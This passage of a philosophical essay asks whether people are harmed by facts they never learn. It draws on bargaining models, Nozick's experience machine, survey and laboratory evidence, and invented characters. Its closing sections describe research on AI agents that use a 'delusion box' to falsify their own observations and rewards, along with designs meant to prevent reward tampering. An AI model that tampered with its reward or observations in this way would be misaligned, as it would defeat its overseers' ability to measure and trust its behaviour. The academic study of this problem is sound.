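The same *w* can go into the small bargaining calculation in *Stratified Utopia*, which leaves out any concern about what others do. The side with mundane values gets 100 points for controlling all the resources near Earth and 1 point for controlling all the distant ones, with partial control earning points in proportion. The side with exotic values gets the reverse. If they split everything equally, each side gets 50.5 points. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gains 49.5 points, for a total of 100 out of a possible 101, in line with Nardo's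 figure of 99%.

Now suppose the mundane side objects to what the exotic side does with the distant resources. It loses points in proportion to the share the exotic side uses, up to *w* points for all of them. Its payoff from the division falls from 100 to 100 − *w*. Its payoff from the equal split also falls, to 50.5 − *w*/2, because the exotic side would already be using half the distant resources. The gain from dividing is therefore 49.5 − *w*/2, which reaches zero when *w* is 99.

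With a *w* of 60, for example, the mundane side gets 40 from the division and 20.5 from the equal split, so it should sign. It still ends up with less than half of what it would get according to Nardo's figures.

The sides might also negotiate a different division. Nardo mentions two standard bargaining rules. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. When *w* is zero, both rules give the full division. The Nash solution remains the full division until *w* passes about 49, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts to shift distant resources to the mundane side as soon as *w* is above zero.

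At a *w* of 60, the exotic side keeps about 91% of the distant resources under the first rule and 81% under the second. The mundane side gets about 45 and 51 points respectively, far below 100. It has little use for its distant galaxies and holds them mainly to keep the exotic side out. Deals like these can benefit both sides even when *w* is well above 99, the point past which the full division is no longer worth signing.

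Someone who minds only whether the practice exists, and not how much of it there is, loses all of *w* under both the division and the equal split, so her gain from dividing is 49.5 however large *w* is. If *w* is 1,000, she gets −900 from the division and −949.5 from the equal split. She should accept the division, though she would still regard the result as a catastrophe.

A firewall would not change any of these figures, because *w* depends on how the exotic side uses its galaxies, not on who hears about it. This is a problem for Nardo's Nothing-To-Mourn Principle, which holds that nobody imagining the best future should find themselves mourning the loss of something. Nardo accepts that contested holy places violate it. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it. Those two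 groups want the same ground, but a large *w* violates the principle even when nobody does. Firewalls could ensure that nobody in the inner shells ever mourns, since no news would reach them, but the principle applies to people imagining the future now, who know what would be happening on both sides of the firewall.

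## The experience machine and facts one never learns

Mara's objection still holds with the barrier in place only if a person can want something that doesn't affect how her own life feels. Nozick (1974), whose framework lets rival communities live side by side, also gave the usual argument that people do want such things. *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks readers whether they would spend their lives in a machine that gave them any experience they liked.

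### Nozick's machines

In the experience machine thought experiment, neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two. Inside, she thinks it is all really happening. Everyone else can also use a machine, so she doesn't need to stay outside to look after them.

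Nozick expects readers to refuse the machine, and gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

He then imagines other machines to see whether these reasons are complete. A transformation machine would turn a person into whoever she would like to be. He thinks surely nobody would use it to acquire a fine character and then enter the experience machine, so something matters besides experience and character. A result machine would produce in the world any result she would have produced herself. He finds this disturbing too, because the machine would be living her life for her, and he suggests that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

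Mara could be happy with a result machine. If it closed Birch's arenas, she would have what she wanted, because she never asked to close them herself. Her objection concerns other people, whereas the reasons for refusing the tank all concern the life of the person refusing it: what she does, what she is like and what she is in touch with.

A later version, from *The Examined Life* (1989), is closer to her case. The experiences it offers include bringing about world peace. Someone who chose that experience would feel they had ended every war, while people outside the machine kept dying in wars.

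### Two arguments from one story

The story supports an argument about what people want:

1. If people cared only about how their lives feel, they would choose the machine.
2. Most people would refuse it, even leaving aside their duties to others.
3. So most people care about something besides how their lives feel.

The experience machine also supports an argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect well-being (how good a life is for the person who lives it). Bramble's survey article *The Experience Machine* (2016) states the argument in two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. The argument concludes that hedonism is false.

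Philosophers disagree about which argument Nozick meant. Bramble reports Feldman's view that Nozick never mentions well-being in the 1974 passage and discusses only what matters to people. Bramble himself attributes the argument about well-being to Nozick, mainly because of a later book in which Nozick writes that connection with reality is important whether or not people desire it.

The argument about wants is the one that bears on Mara's complaint. Its weak point is step 1, which assumes that people choose in line with what they care about. Someone who cares only about feelings might still refuse the machine because she dislikes change or doubts that it would work. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, therefore treat the conclusion as an inference to the best explanation of people's refusals, and list evidence that other explanations are better.

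### What people chose

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, put the original case to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of 79 students, 66 (84%) preferred reality, but not always for the reasons Nozick had in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing.

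In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, turned the question round. A visitor explains that the reader's whole life so far has taken place inside an experience machine. In the wording quoted in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), the staff apologize for connecting the wrong person. They offer a choice between going back to real life and staying in the machine with no memory of the conversation. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the answers of undergraduates who had never studied philosophy:

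| What the students heard about their real life | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The groups were small. The 13% in the prison version, for example, was three students out of 24.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a well-known example. Experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. Only about 10% swapped, although on average about half should have preferred the other gift. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a reason why people might refuse the machine.

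Status quo bias can explain why more people choose reality when the story starts in reality, but not why 54% of the students in the first row chose to leave the only life they had known for one they knew nothing about. If they had cared only about how life feels and disliked change, they should have stayed. Some may just have been curious, but a wish for a real life is an obvious explanation.

The philosopher Basil Smith thought that the reversed cases exaggerate the bias because they treat relationships differently from Nozick's case. In the reversed cases, a person who unplugs may lose everyone she knows. Weijers accepts that this could enlarge the effect, but not that it explains all of it. In a version that stressed how different real life would be, 59% of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine. Smith gave a similar case to a more varied group from two countries, and 71% stayed.

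Weijers tried to eliminate the bias. In his version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. Participants judged what would be best for Boris himself. About 55% of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's original case.

But that version changes several things at once. An earlier run, with students in Wellington in 2011, tested the effect of the fifty-fifty history alone. When Boris was simply offered a place in the machine, 45 of 93 students (48%) said he should accept. When he had already spent half his life in one, 75 of 124 (60%) chose it for him. This 12-point gap is borderline statistically significant and much smaller than the 39-point gap between Boris and the original case, so something else, perhaps the fact that the choice is for a stranger, probably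 matters more.

The machinery itself also puts people off. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the two offers are hardly comparable, since the pill changes how people feel but not their view of the world.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argued that Weijers's result does not support hedonism. Boris's life in the machine is far more pleasant than his real one, so participants could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. The prison and Monaco results fit this reading, because more people chose reality when it was pleasant. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people, recruited online, which was better for Boris. Seventy-three chose the real life. Most of the eight who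 chose the machine had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's version resembles the test that identifies Mara's preference, since experience stays the same and only the facts vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes it for not letting participants answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that participants give up nothing by choosing reality. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it, so the result shows which way people lean but not how much they would give up for reality.

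### Mara's pill

Suppose Mara can either take a pill that makes her wrongly believe the fights have ended, or have the arenas closed and go on believing that people die there. Either way, she will forget that she made the choice, and nothing else in Alder will change. The pill would make her happier, but she chooses to have the arenas closed.

Both options leave her with a false belief about Birch, so a wish to be in contact with reality gives her no reason to prefer either one. Nozick's explanation of why people refuse the tank therefore does not explain her choice. Explaining it requires the further premise that people care about what happens to others for its own sake, even when they take no part in it and never learn of it. Someone could agree with everything in Nozick's passage and reject this premise, wanting his own friends and achievements to be real without caring what happens in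 Birch.

Most of the experiments do not test the premise, because they ask where one person should live. Inglis (2021), described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes closer. It asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives pure pleasure without virtual reality. Only 5.3% thought it a good future that people should try to achieve. But participants may have answered this way because they found the idea boring or disgusting, and nobody had to choose between personal comfort and the fate of others. Studies of what people will give up for strangers, or for wildlife they will never see, provide more direct evidence.

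Many doubts about the tank do not apply to Mara. She stays in the real world and keeps her family, her work and all but one of her memories. She also does not exchange a familiar life for an unfamiliar one.

She could still be attached to the way things are, but that would not clearly favour either option, since the pill changes her belief but not the arenas, and closing the arenas changes them but not her belief. Weijers checks for status quo bias with what Bostrom and Ord call the reversal test, which changes the starting point. Suppose Mara took the pill years ago, and a visitor like De Brigard's now tells her so. She can forget the visit and carry on, or she can have the arenas closed and go back to believing that they are full. If she still closes them, status quo bias cannot be the reason, since her choice changes both the world and the state of mind she had.

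Other doubts do carry over. Mara may not trust a drug that alters beliefs, or she might refuse the pill because taking it would make her ashamed for a minute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about the distress of plugging in, and compares avoiding that distress to putting off the dentist. A person who cared only about her feelings should accept a minute of shame for decades of peace of mind, but people are often shortsighted. Asking Mara whether she would want a friend to make the choice for her, without telling her, removes the shame. If she would still want the arenas closed, avoiding shame is not her only reason.

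Whether moral concern is relevant depends on the question. The experiments are about a person's own good, so moral concern confounds the results. Some participants answered that they had responsibilities to others, and one philosopher wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. Mara's concern for others is part of what she wants, but it would confound a judgment about whether closing the arenas would be good for her.

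Her choice also avoids the weakness in Rowland's version, because she gives up her peace of mind by making it. She would give up less by taking a pill like Hindriks and Douven's. It would lift her mood and leave her knowing about the fights, so she could still offer Birch a trade.

### Wanting something and being better off

Mara wants the arenas closed, but it does not follow that closing them would make her better off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with wealth, which most people value, though someone who does not is not necessarily mistaken. An argument from what people want to what is good for them has to make the more modest claim that the best explanation of why they want something is that it is good for them.

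For Mara's wish, there is a better explanation close at hand: people die in the arenas.

The experiments often conflate the two questions. Nozick asks readers what they would choose, while Weijers asks what would be best for Boris. Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, discusses people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Other researchers have attributed this to bias, and Löhr found the same problem among philosophers. But some of these people might be consistent, because a person can insist on a real life for herself and still think that a stranger would be better off in the machine.

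To show that hidden facts affect well-being, one has to reject the experience requirement, the view that nothing makes a person better or worse off unless it affects her experience. Nozick's original case is a poor test of this view because life in the tank feels different from life outside, so a better test compares two lives that feel exactly the same.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kagan's example of the deceived businessman, which compares two lives. In one, a successful man is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the other, he has the same experiences, but everyone is deceiving him for their own gain. Most people judge the first life better. Nozick appeals to the same reaction when he says that few parents would want their children's happiness to depend on deceptions they never discovered.

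According to the experience requirement, the two lives are equally good for the businessman. Its defenders say this because, as Bramble puts it, many people feel that something with no effect on a person's experience does not "touch" her in the way that a benefit or a harm must. The deception never spoiled an evening for the businessman or kept him awake at night. A defender can agree that the story is sad and that his family behaved badly, and still deny that the deception made his life worse for him.

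Hedonists also offer explanations of why the deceived life seems worse. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that moral judgments interfere when people compare a real life with an identical one inside a machine, because only the real life benefits other people. Anger at the family may likewise affect how readers judge Kagan's story. Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty were better at avoiding deception and so had more surviving children. If so, people would recoil from a deception that nobody ever discovers, even if it did no harm.

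Bramble is not convinced by explanations of this kind. Almost any judgment about well-being, including the judgment that pleasure is good, might have such a history, so defenders of these explanations need to say which judgments people can trust. He also finds it highly intuitive that the machine would not be best for a person, though he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake.

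Intuitions about the experience requirement itself are also unsteady. When Weijers asked people without philosophical training whether an event they never experienced could affect how well their lives went, they answered confidently, but their answers often contradicted what they would say about a particular case, such as an insult behind someone's back. The businessman's case is good evidence against the experience requirement, but a defender who has weighed these explanations can reasonably still accept the requirement.

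### The businessman and the stranger on the train

Even if the businessman is worse off, Mara may not be. He is deceived about his own marriage and career, whereas the fights take place in other people's lives. In this way she is more like Parfit with the sick stranger he met on a train. Parfit's Success Theory counts only preferences about a person's own life, so it treats the businessman's case differently from hers.

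Suppose the stranger dies and Parfit never hears of it. The table shows what three views of well-being imply when a person never learns a fact.

| Hidden fact | Experience requirement | Success Theory | All preferences count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The businessman's family despises him | Not worse off | Worse off | Worse off |
| The stranger on the train dies | Parfit is not worse off | Parfit is not worse off | Parfit is worse off |
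| The fights continue after Mara takes the pill | Mara is not worse off | Mara is not worse off | Mara is worse off |

Mara is worse off because of the fights themselves only in the last column. The Success Theory might still imply that the pill makes her worse off, since most people want not to be deceived about anything, but that harm would come from the deception rather than the fights. She would be harmed in the same way if she closed the arenas and went on believing that they were full.

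Her history could change the middle column. If she had campaigned against the arenas for thirty years, she would want her campaign to have succeeded, which is a preference about her own life. The hidden fights would then make her life's work a failure, much as the exile in Parfit's other story fails as a parent without knowing it. A neighbour who wished just as strongly for the fights to end, but had never done anything about it, would not be worse off.

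Feldman has suggested truth-adjusted hedonism as a position between hedonism and its critics. On this view, as Bramble describes it, a pleasure adds more to well-being if the person is pleased about something true. Mara's relief after taking the pill would count for less than the same relief if the arenas really were empty. But if she closes them and never finds out, she gets no pleasure from the closure, so on this view she gains nothing from it.

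### A judge who counts only well-being

If the standard is what Mara wants, the barrier has not dealt with her objection, because the fights continue.

It might, if the judge goes by Mara's well-being and accepts the experience requirement. The barrier alone would not be enough, since Mara knows the terms and knowing them upsets her. But if she took the pill, or had grown up without ever hearing of Birch, the judge would find that the fights did not make her worse off. A judge who held the Success Theory would often agree, though not about the campaigner.

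Either judge can disapprove of the fights. Someone who dies in the arena loses every experience she would otherwise have had, and no barrier restores those experiences. A judge could therefore want the arenas closed for the fighters' sake and still think that Mara has no grounds for complaint.

But suppose Birch could revive its dead fighters the next morning, and that they enjoyed all of it. A judge who accepted the experience requirement would then have no reason to prefer closing the arenas over handing out pills in Alder, and would choose whichever was cheaper.

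## Evidence on whether people care about what they never observe

Mara is an invented character, and real people might take the pill. Whether a barrier would satisfy most of them depends on how many share her wish, how many are more like Jonas, and how many mainly want to think well of themselves. The closest evidence comes from economists, some of whom have asked what people would pay to protect wildlife they will never see, while others have observed how often people avoid finding out whether their choices harm a stranger.

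### Paying for a place one will never visit

In 1967 the economist John Krutilla argued that people can value a wild place they never plan to visit, because they want it to exist. Economists call this existence value or passive-use value. *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill*, an article in the magazine Resources, suggests that this value may come from a wish to preserve nature for future generations or from a sense of stewardship.

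Existence value is hard to measure because it leaves no trace in people's behavior. Anglers show how much they value a lake by what they spend to get there, but someone who only wants the lake to exist spends nothing. Economists therefore use contingent valuation, in which they describe a change to survey respondents and ask what they would pay for it.

The best-known case followed the wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989. The State of Alaska, preparing to sue, commissioned a survey, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. They spent 18 months on the questionnaire, then sent interviewers to a random sample of American homes. About 75% of eligible households took part.

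Interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the choice. They said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction and that numbers should recover within three to five years. They showed photographs of living birds but not oiled ones, to avoid inflating the answers. They then described a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, which would prevent another such spill. Each household would pay a one-time federal tax. Interviewers quoted different amounts to different people and asked how they would vote.

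| Tax per household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Follow-up questions offered a higher or lower price. The researchers used all the answers to estimate that the median household would pay about $30 and the average household about $97. The average depends on the curve they fitted to the data. A cautious calculation that assumes no particular curve gives a lower bound of $53.60, and about two-fifths of that comes from the 9% of households willing to pay more than $250.

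About 30% of those who heard the $10 price rejected it and then rejected $5. At most, this 30% could be wholly indifferent, but it probably includes people who refused for other reasons, such as thinking that the ships would not work or that the oil companies should pay for everything.

The votes are evidence against the idea that people care only about what they see for themselves, since most American households are far from the Sound. They are much weaker evidence that people are like Mara, because another spill would be on the evening news, and someone who only hated hearing about dead seabirds would have good reason to vote for the escort ships.

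### Whether payments follow the facts

If people pay to protect birds for the birds' own sake, they should generally pay more to save more of them. Kahneman and Knetsch reported in 1992 that people offered almost as much for a narrow public good as for a much broader one that included it. They suggested that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing, which a small cause can provide as well as a large one. In another survey, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

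Diamond and Hausman argued in 1994 that contingent valuation does not measure the preferences it is meant to measure. Alaska paid for the survey about the Exxon Valdez spill, while Exxon sponsored a conference volume, edited by Hausman, that contained much of the criticism of the method.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency writing rules on compensation for such damage, asked a panel of social scientists to assess the criticisms. The panel, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, concluded in 1993 that these surveys can provide useful information about passive-use value if they follow strict guidelines. It also said that a survey is unreliable if its answers vary too little with the size of the damage. Carson and colleagues reply that answers to well-designed surveys about a single good do vary with what is on offer. Their Alaska survey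 had already followed most of the panel's advice, but it described a spill of the same size to everyone, so the votes in the table can't show whether answers vary with the size of the damage.

The two sides were no closer to agreement in 2012, when the Journal of Economic Perspectives published more articles on the subject. Carson defended contingent valuation as a practical option when no prices exist, and Hausman wrote in the title of his article that the method had gone from dubious to hopeless.

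Flat payments don't prove that people are indifferent to the facts. Someone who minds that arenas exist at all might pay as much to close a small one as a large one, if it were the last one left. This explanation fits the bird survey less well, because there is no obvious reason to mind the first 2,000 deaths and hardly mind the next 198,000. Moral satisfaction is a plausible explanation there, although people may also just be bad at turning large numbers into dollars.

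Gifts to charity involve real money, but they raise a similar problem because donors often never learn whether their gifts did any good. Niehaus models a donor who interprets this lack of feedback in whatever way maximizes his expected utility. Such a donor wants to help, but a charity that achieved nothing might satisfy him as much as one that saved lives.

### Moral wiggle room

The experiments on ignorance use real money and a real stranger. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had each participant choose between two options, A and B, each of which paid both the participant and a stranger they would never identify. The table shows the payments in the game's two versions, with the participant's first and the stranger's second.

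| Choice | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 and $1 | $6 and $5 |
| B | $5 and $5 | $5 and $1 |

When participants knew that they were in the conflict game, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger got four more. Another group knew only that the two games were equally likely, but could click a button to find out for free which one they were playing. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) reports that 44% never clicked, and that 86% of those took the extra dollar. In the conflict game, 37% of this group chose B, compared with 74% of the first group.

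People might not click the button because clicking takes a little effort, or because they judge harm through inaction less harshly than harm through action. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that did not. Participants had to open one of them, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. More than half still chose not to know, and the share choosing B fell from 78% to 22%. Only 27 people made these choices, but larger studies have found the same main result. In a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants by Vu and colleagues, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information.

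*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies of this game, depending on the setting.

Spiekermann points out that preferences about who gets how much cannot explain these results. A person who would give up a dollar for the stranger in the conflict game should want to know whether she is playing that game, since finding out is free. If she would rather not know, she seems to have a knowledge preference. She may want to avoid learning that she has hurt someone, or to keep thinking of herself as kind.

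### Ignorance and indifference

But she might still care what happens to the stranger. Suppose she values each dollar the stranger receives as much as 30 cents of her own. In the conflict game, choosing B costs her a dollar and gives the stranger four more, which she values at $1.20. If she doesn't look, she should choose A, because either choice gives the stranger $3 on average. Looking changes her decision only in the conflict game, where it leaves her the equivalent of 20 cents better off. Since that game comes up half the time, the information is worth 10 cents to her. Laziness or slight discomfort at the thought of bad news would be enough to stop her from looking.

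Looking would be worth $1.50 to someone who valued the stranger's dollars as much as her own. Not looking is better evidence against concern that strong, but people who don't look may still care about the stranger to a lesser degree.

*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) tested how much people avoid information to protect their self-image. In the control condition, the decision maker's payment went to another participant, so decision makers could not gain by being selfish and needed no excuse for it. Between 41% and 56% still avoided the information, compared with 62% to 73% in the usual game. Across six studies, Exley and Kessler attributed only 14% to 34% of the avoidance to image concerns.

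Much of the rest seems to come from how the experiment presents the choice. In one study, 65% avoided the information when they could skip it, but only 21% did when they first had to say whether they wanted it. When people saw all the payments and helping cost nothing, more than 90% chose the option that was better for the other participant, so many of those who do not look will help once they know the facts.

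Spiekermann suggests another, more principled explanation from his work with Weiss, which is that some participants think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know their choice would cause harm. If so, they sincerely care about fairness, though they may be wrong about what it requires.

All these participants are deciding what to do themselves, whereas nobody in Alder runs Birch's arenas, so the experiments apply most directly to the citizen who minds whether Alder's steel ends up in Birch's swords. She might sincerely want no part in the killing and still never ask where the steel goes. The experiments also suggest that more people will probably stay ignorant if reports about exports arrive only on request than if they arrive unless someone refuses them. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply when participants saw the payments by default.

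### How common are objections to other people's ideal worlds?

None of this research measures how many people want to stop a practice that others have chosen for themselves. Preventing another oil spill would not have taken away anyone's way of life, and the stranger in the laboratory wanted the money. Stopping the fights in Birch would deny the fighters something they want.

Dave and Dodds (2012), in *Nosy Preferences, Benevolence, and Efficiency*, model people who care about other people's specific actions as well as how well off other people are. They work out when a classic impossibility result in social choice still holds for such people. They also apply the model to people who compare their own consumption with their neighbours', and identify the conditions under which the harm from these comparisons can be overcome without government policy. Because the paper is theoretical, it describes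 the effects nosy preferences would have but doesn't measure how many people have them.

Nardo and the critical reader of *Stratified Utopia* also disagreed about how common irreconcilable values are. Nardo thinks they are rare. Both accepted that this is an empirical question, but neither offered data. The reader named the writer Brian Tomasik, who thinks nature is full of suffering, and mentioned people who think nature is valuable in itself. These examples show that such conflicts exist, but not how common they are. Nardo's evidence about ordinary values is introspective. When he imagines a universe ten times larger, the part of him that likes weekend parties is no happier. This suggests that he doesn't need more galaxies for his parties, but he might still mind what other people do with their galaxies.

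Nardo's main reply is that people horrified by nature usually care about scale, and so care mostly about distant galaxies. This helps if those people get the galaxies. But if some galaxies go to people who want to fill them with wilderness, caring about scale strengthens the objection, because there would be far more suffering to object to.

The reader also expected people's moral views to diverge further as their power grew. If so, a survey today would underestimate the conflict, since few people have had reason to form an opinion on what should fill a galaxy. Counting the people on each side would also not be enough. In the Exxon Valdez survey, a small minority accounted for much of the total value. A small group that strongly opposes a practice could likewise matter a great deal to a settlement, especially if it has bargaining power.

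### An experiment with true and false reports

An ordinary experiment cannot distinguish Jonas from Mara, even if it uses real money. In the simple model of loss, *k* is how much a person minds knowing about a practice and *w* is how much she minds that it happens. If she receives only accurate information, her credence that it happens matches the actual odds, so the amount she would pay to lower those odds depends only on the sum *k* + *w*. Jonas and Mara would both pay 5 to cut the chance of the practice from 1 to 0.5, so the sum is 10 for each of them.

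To separate the two numbers, an experimenter has to vary the facts and the report independently, which gives four cases.

| | She hears that it stopped | She hears that it continues |
|---|---|---|
| It stopped | 0 | *k* |
| It continues | *w* | *k* + *w* |

Participants have to choose between the four cases beforehand, rather than be assigned to one and asked how they feel afterwards. Mara would know only the report, so she would feel the same whether or not the practice had stopped. Even if everyone were like her, the results would show no effect of the facts.

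A participant who chooses a false report will not believe it unless she can't tell which report is false. Suppose forty volunteers in distant cities are each willing to burn a flag at home, which the participant thinks is wrong. Months later she will receive an email about each of them. She knows that 38 will be true and two will be false, and that the experimenters will pick the two at random, so she has good reason to believe any particular email.

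She then makes two decisions. The first is how much of her fee she would give up to stop one of the 38 from burning a flag and get a true email saying so, which is *k* + *w*. The second is about the two volunteers with false emails, who either burn their flags while the emails deny it or don't burn them while the emails say they did. She would pay *w* − *k* per volunteer to have the flags not burned, and this amount is negative if she prefers the other arrangement, which Jonas would pay for. Someone who pays $3 per volunteer in the first decision and $1 in the second has a *w* of $2 and a *k* of $1.

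These sums are approximate because they assume that the two reactions add up and that she fully believes the emails. She might also pay the dollar because it makes her feel principled at the moment of choosing, even if she cares little about the flags. The experimenters could check this by adding several hundred volunteers and raising the number of flags with false emails from two to twenty. If she only wanted to feel principled, she would have little reason to pay more for twenty flags than for two.

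## Agreeing to forget or to be deceived

Jonas signed the terms, so he knows what they allow, and a barrier cannot remove that knowledge. Alder has three options for hiding the fact itself. Doctors could remove the signatories' memories of Birch. The signatories could agree to be told falsely that Birch has closed its arenas. Or they could live with what they know and never tell their descendants.

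On the day of signing, Ines has little reason to want any of these, because the barrier already spares her the sight of the fights. She might want the memory removal if she once saw footage that still comes back to her at night. Jonas would gladly accept the memory removal. He would also accept the false assurance if it could convince him, but that would be difficult. Silence towards the descendants would not ease his own distress, though he may want to spare his grandchildren the same knowledge.

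If Mara agreed to forget the arenas, people would still die in them. She judges that future by what she wants now, which is for the deaths to stop, so forgetting would do nothing to meet her objection. She may still want to forget for her own relief. Petra's objections are mixed, and forgetting would remove only the part that comes from knowing.

Forgetting would also be a disadvantage for Mara, because she could no longer offer Birch a trade or persuade anyone else to offer one. If the signatories said nothing to the descendants, nobody in Alder could do either after the last signatory died.

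The operation would be hard to do cleanly, because Jonas would have to forget the negotiations, the reason for the barrier and his own agreement to forget. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study a mathematical version of the problem, in which an artificial agent's surroundings can alter its record of the past. The agent can prove the record false if it contains an action that the agent would never have chosen. But the surroundings can let the record grow and then cut off the latest part, any number of times, without creating such a contradiction. An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing time, so the surroundings would have to fill the gap with invented events. Orseau and Ring argue that some kinds of agent could never detect even this. Jonas has a calendar and neighbours, so his doctors would have to invent an account of what he did during the negotiations,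 and everyone he met would have to go along with it.

### The delusion box

Research on artificial agents contains a formal parallel to the difference between these citizens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally rational agent would do if it could falsify its own observations.

At each step, the agent chooses an action and a program for a device called the delusion box. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent, and the program can replace the true observation with any other. At first, the box leaves observations unchanged.

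One of their agents receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step as part of its observation. The box lets it set that reward to 1 every time. Suppose that after some exploration its credence that the box exists is *p*, and that it would earn *r* per step on average without using the box. Using the box is then worth at least *p* per step, while leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), so using the box is better once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that would otherwise earn 0.5 therefore uses the box by the time its credence passes two-thirds.

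Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. An agent whose goal is a certain series of observations can forge them faster than it can bring them about. An agent that scores points for predicting its next observation can program a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because forged observations teach it nothing about its surroundings. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that most of these results rest on informal arguments, not complete proofs.

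Ines, like the agents that use the box, has a preference about what she observes. Jonas's preference is about what he believes, so the box would help him only if he forgot that he had programmed it.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, designed an agent that would not use the box. It learns a model of its surroundings from its observations and actions, and its goals refer to things in that model. Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs, which were out of sight but, he believed, resting in the kitchen. Because he cares how they are, he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing. A film on television also shows him things that are not happening, but he knows it is make-believe, so it does not change his beliefs about the dogs.

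In one of his two worked examples, a switch holds its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it can be sure of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the box on, it could make the switch appear in any position. But its model accounts for the box, so the agent predicts that only half its guesses would be right and leaves the box off.

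The agent can work this out only because its record includes its own use of the box. If it could erase that part of the record, its later self might take the forged observations for real ones. That later self would be content, but the agent decides beforehand, using the model and goals it has at that point. Hibbard also proves that such an agent would not rewrite its goals to make them easier to satisfy, because the rewrite would gain it nothing by its current goals. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that its surroundings can neither read nor alter its program. Mara likewise places no value on forgetting, because it would gain her nothing by her current goals.

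The parallel is imperfect because Hibbard's agent needs to see the switch to guess well. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by looking. Similarly, if nothing Mara did could ever affect Birch, she would have no practical reason to refuse to forget, but she still would not count forgetting as progress on the fights.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recasts Hibbard's proposal as a reward based on the agent's beliefs. According to the paper, this works only if observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done its task and whatever computes the reward interprets the beliefs correctly. The interpretation could go wrong if the agent changed how it stores its beliefs. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean 90% confidence in one state of the world today and in the opposite state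 tomorrow, so the same reward rule would encourage opposite behavior. An agent that plans as if it will always use its present model has no incentive to tamper with that model.

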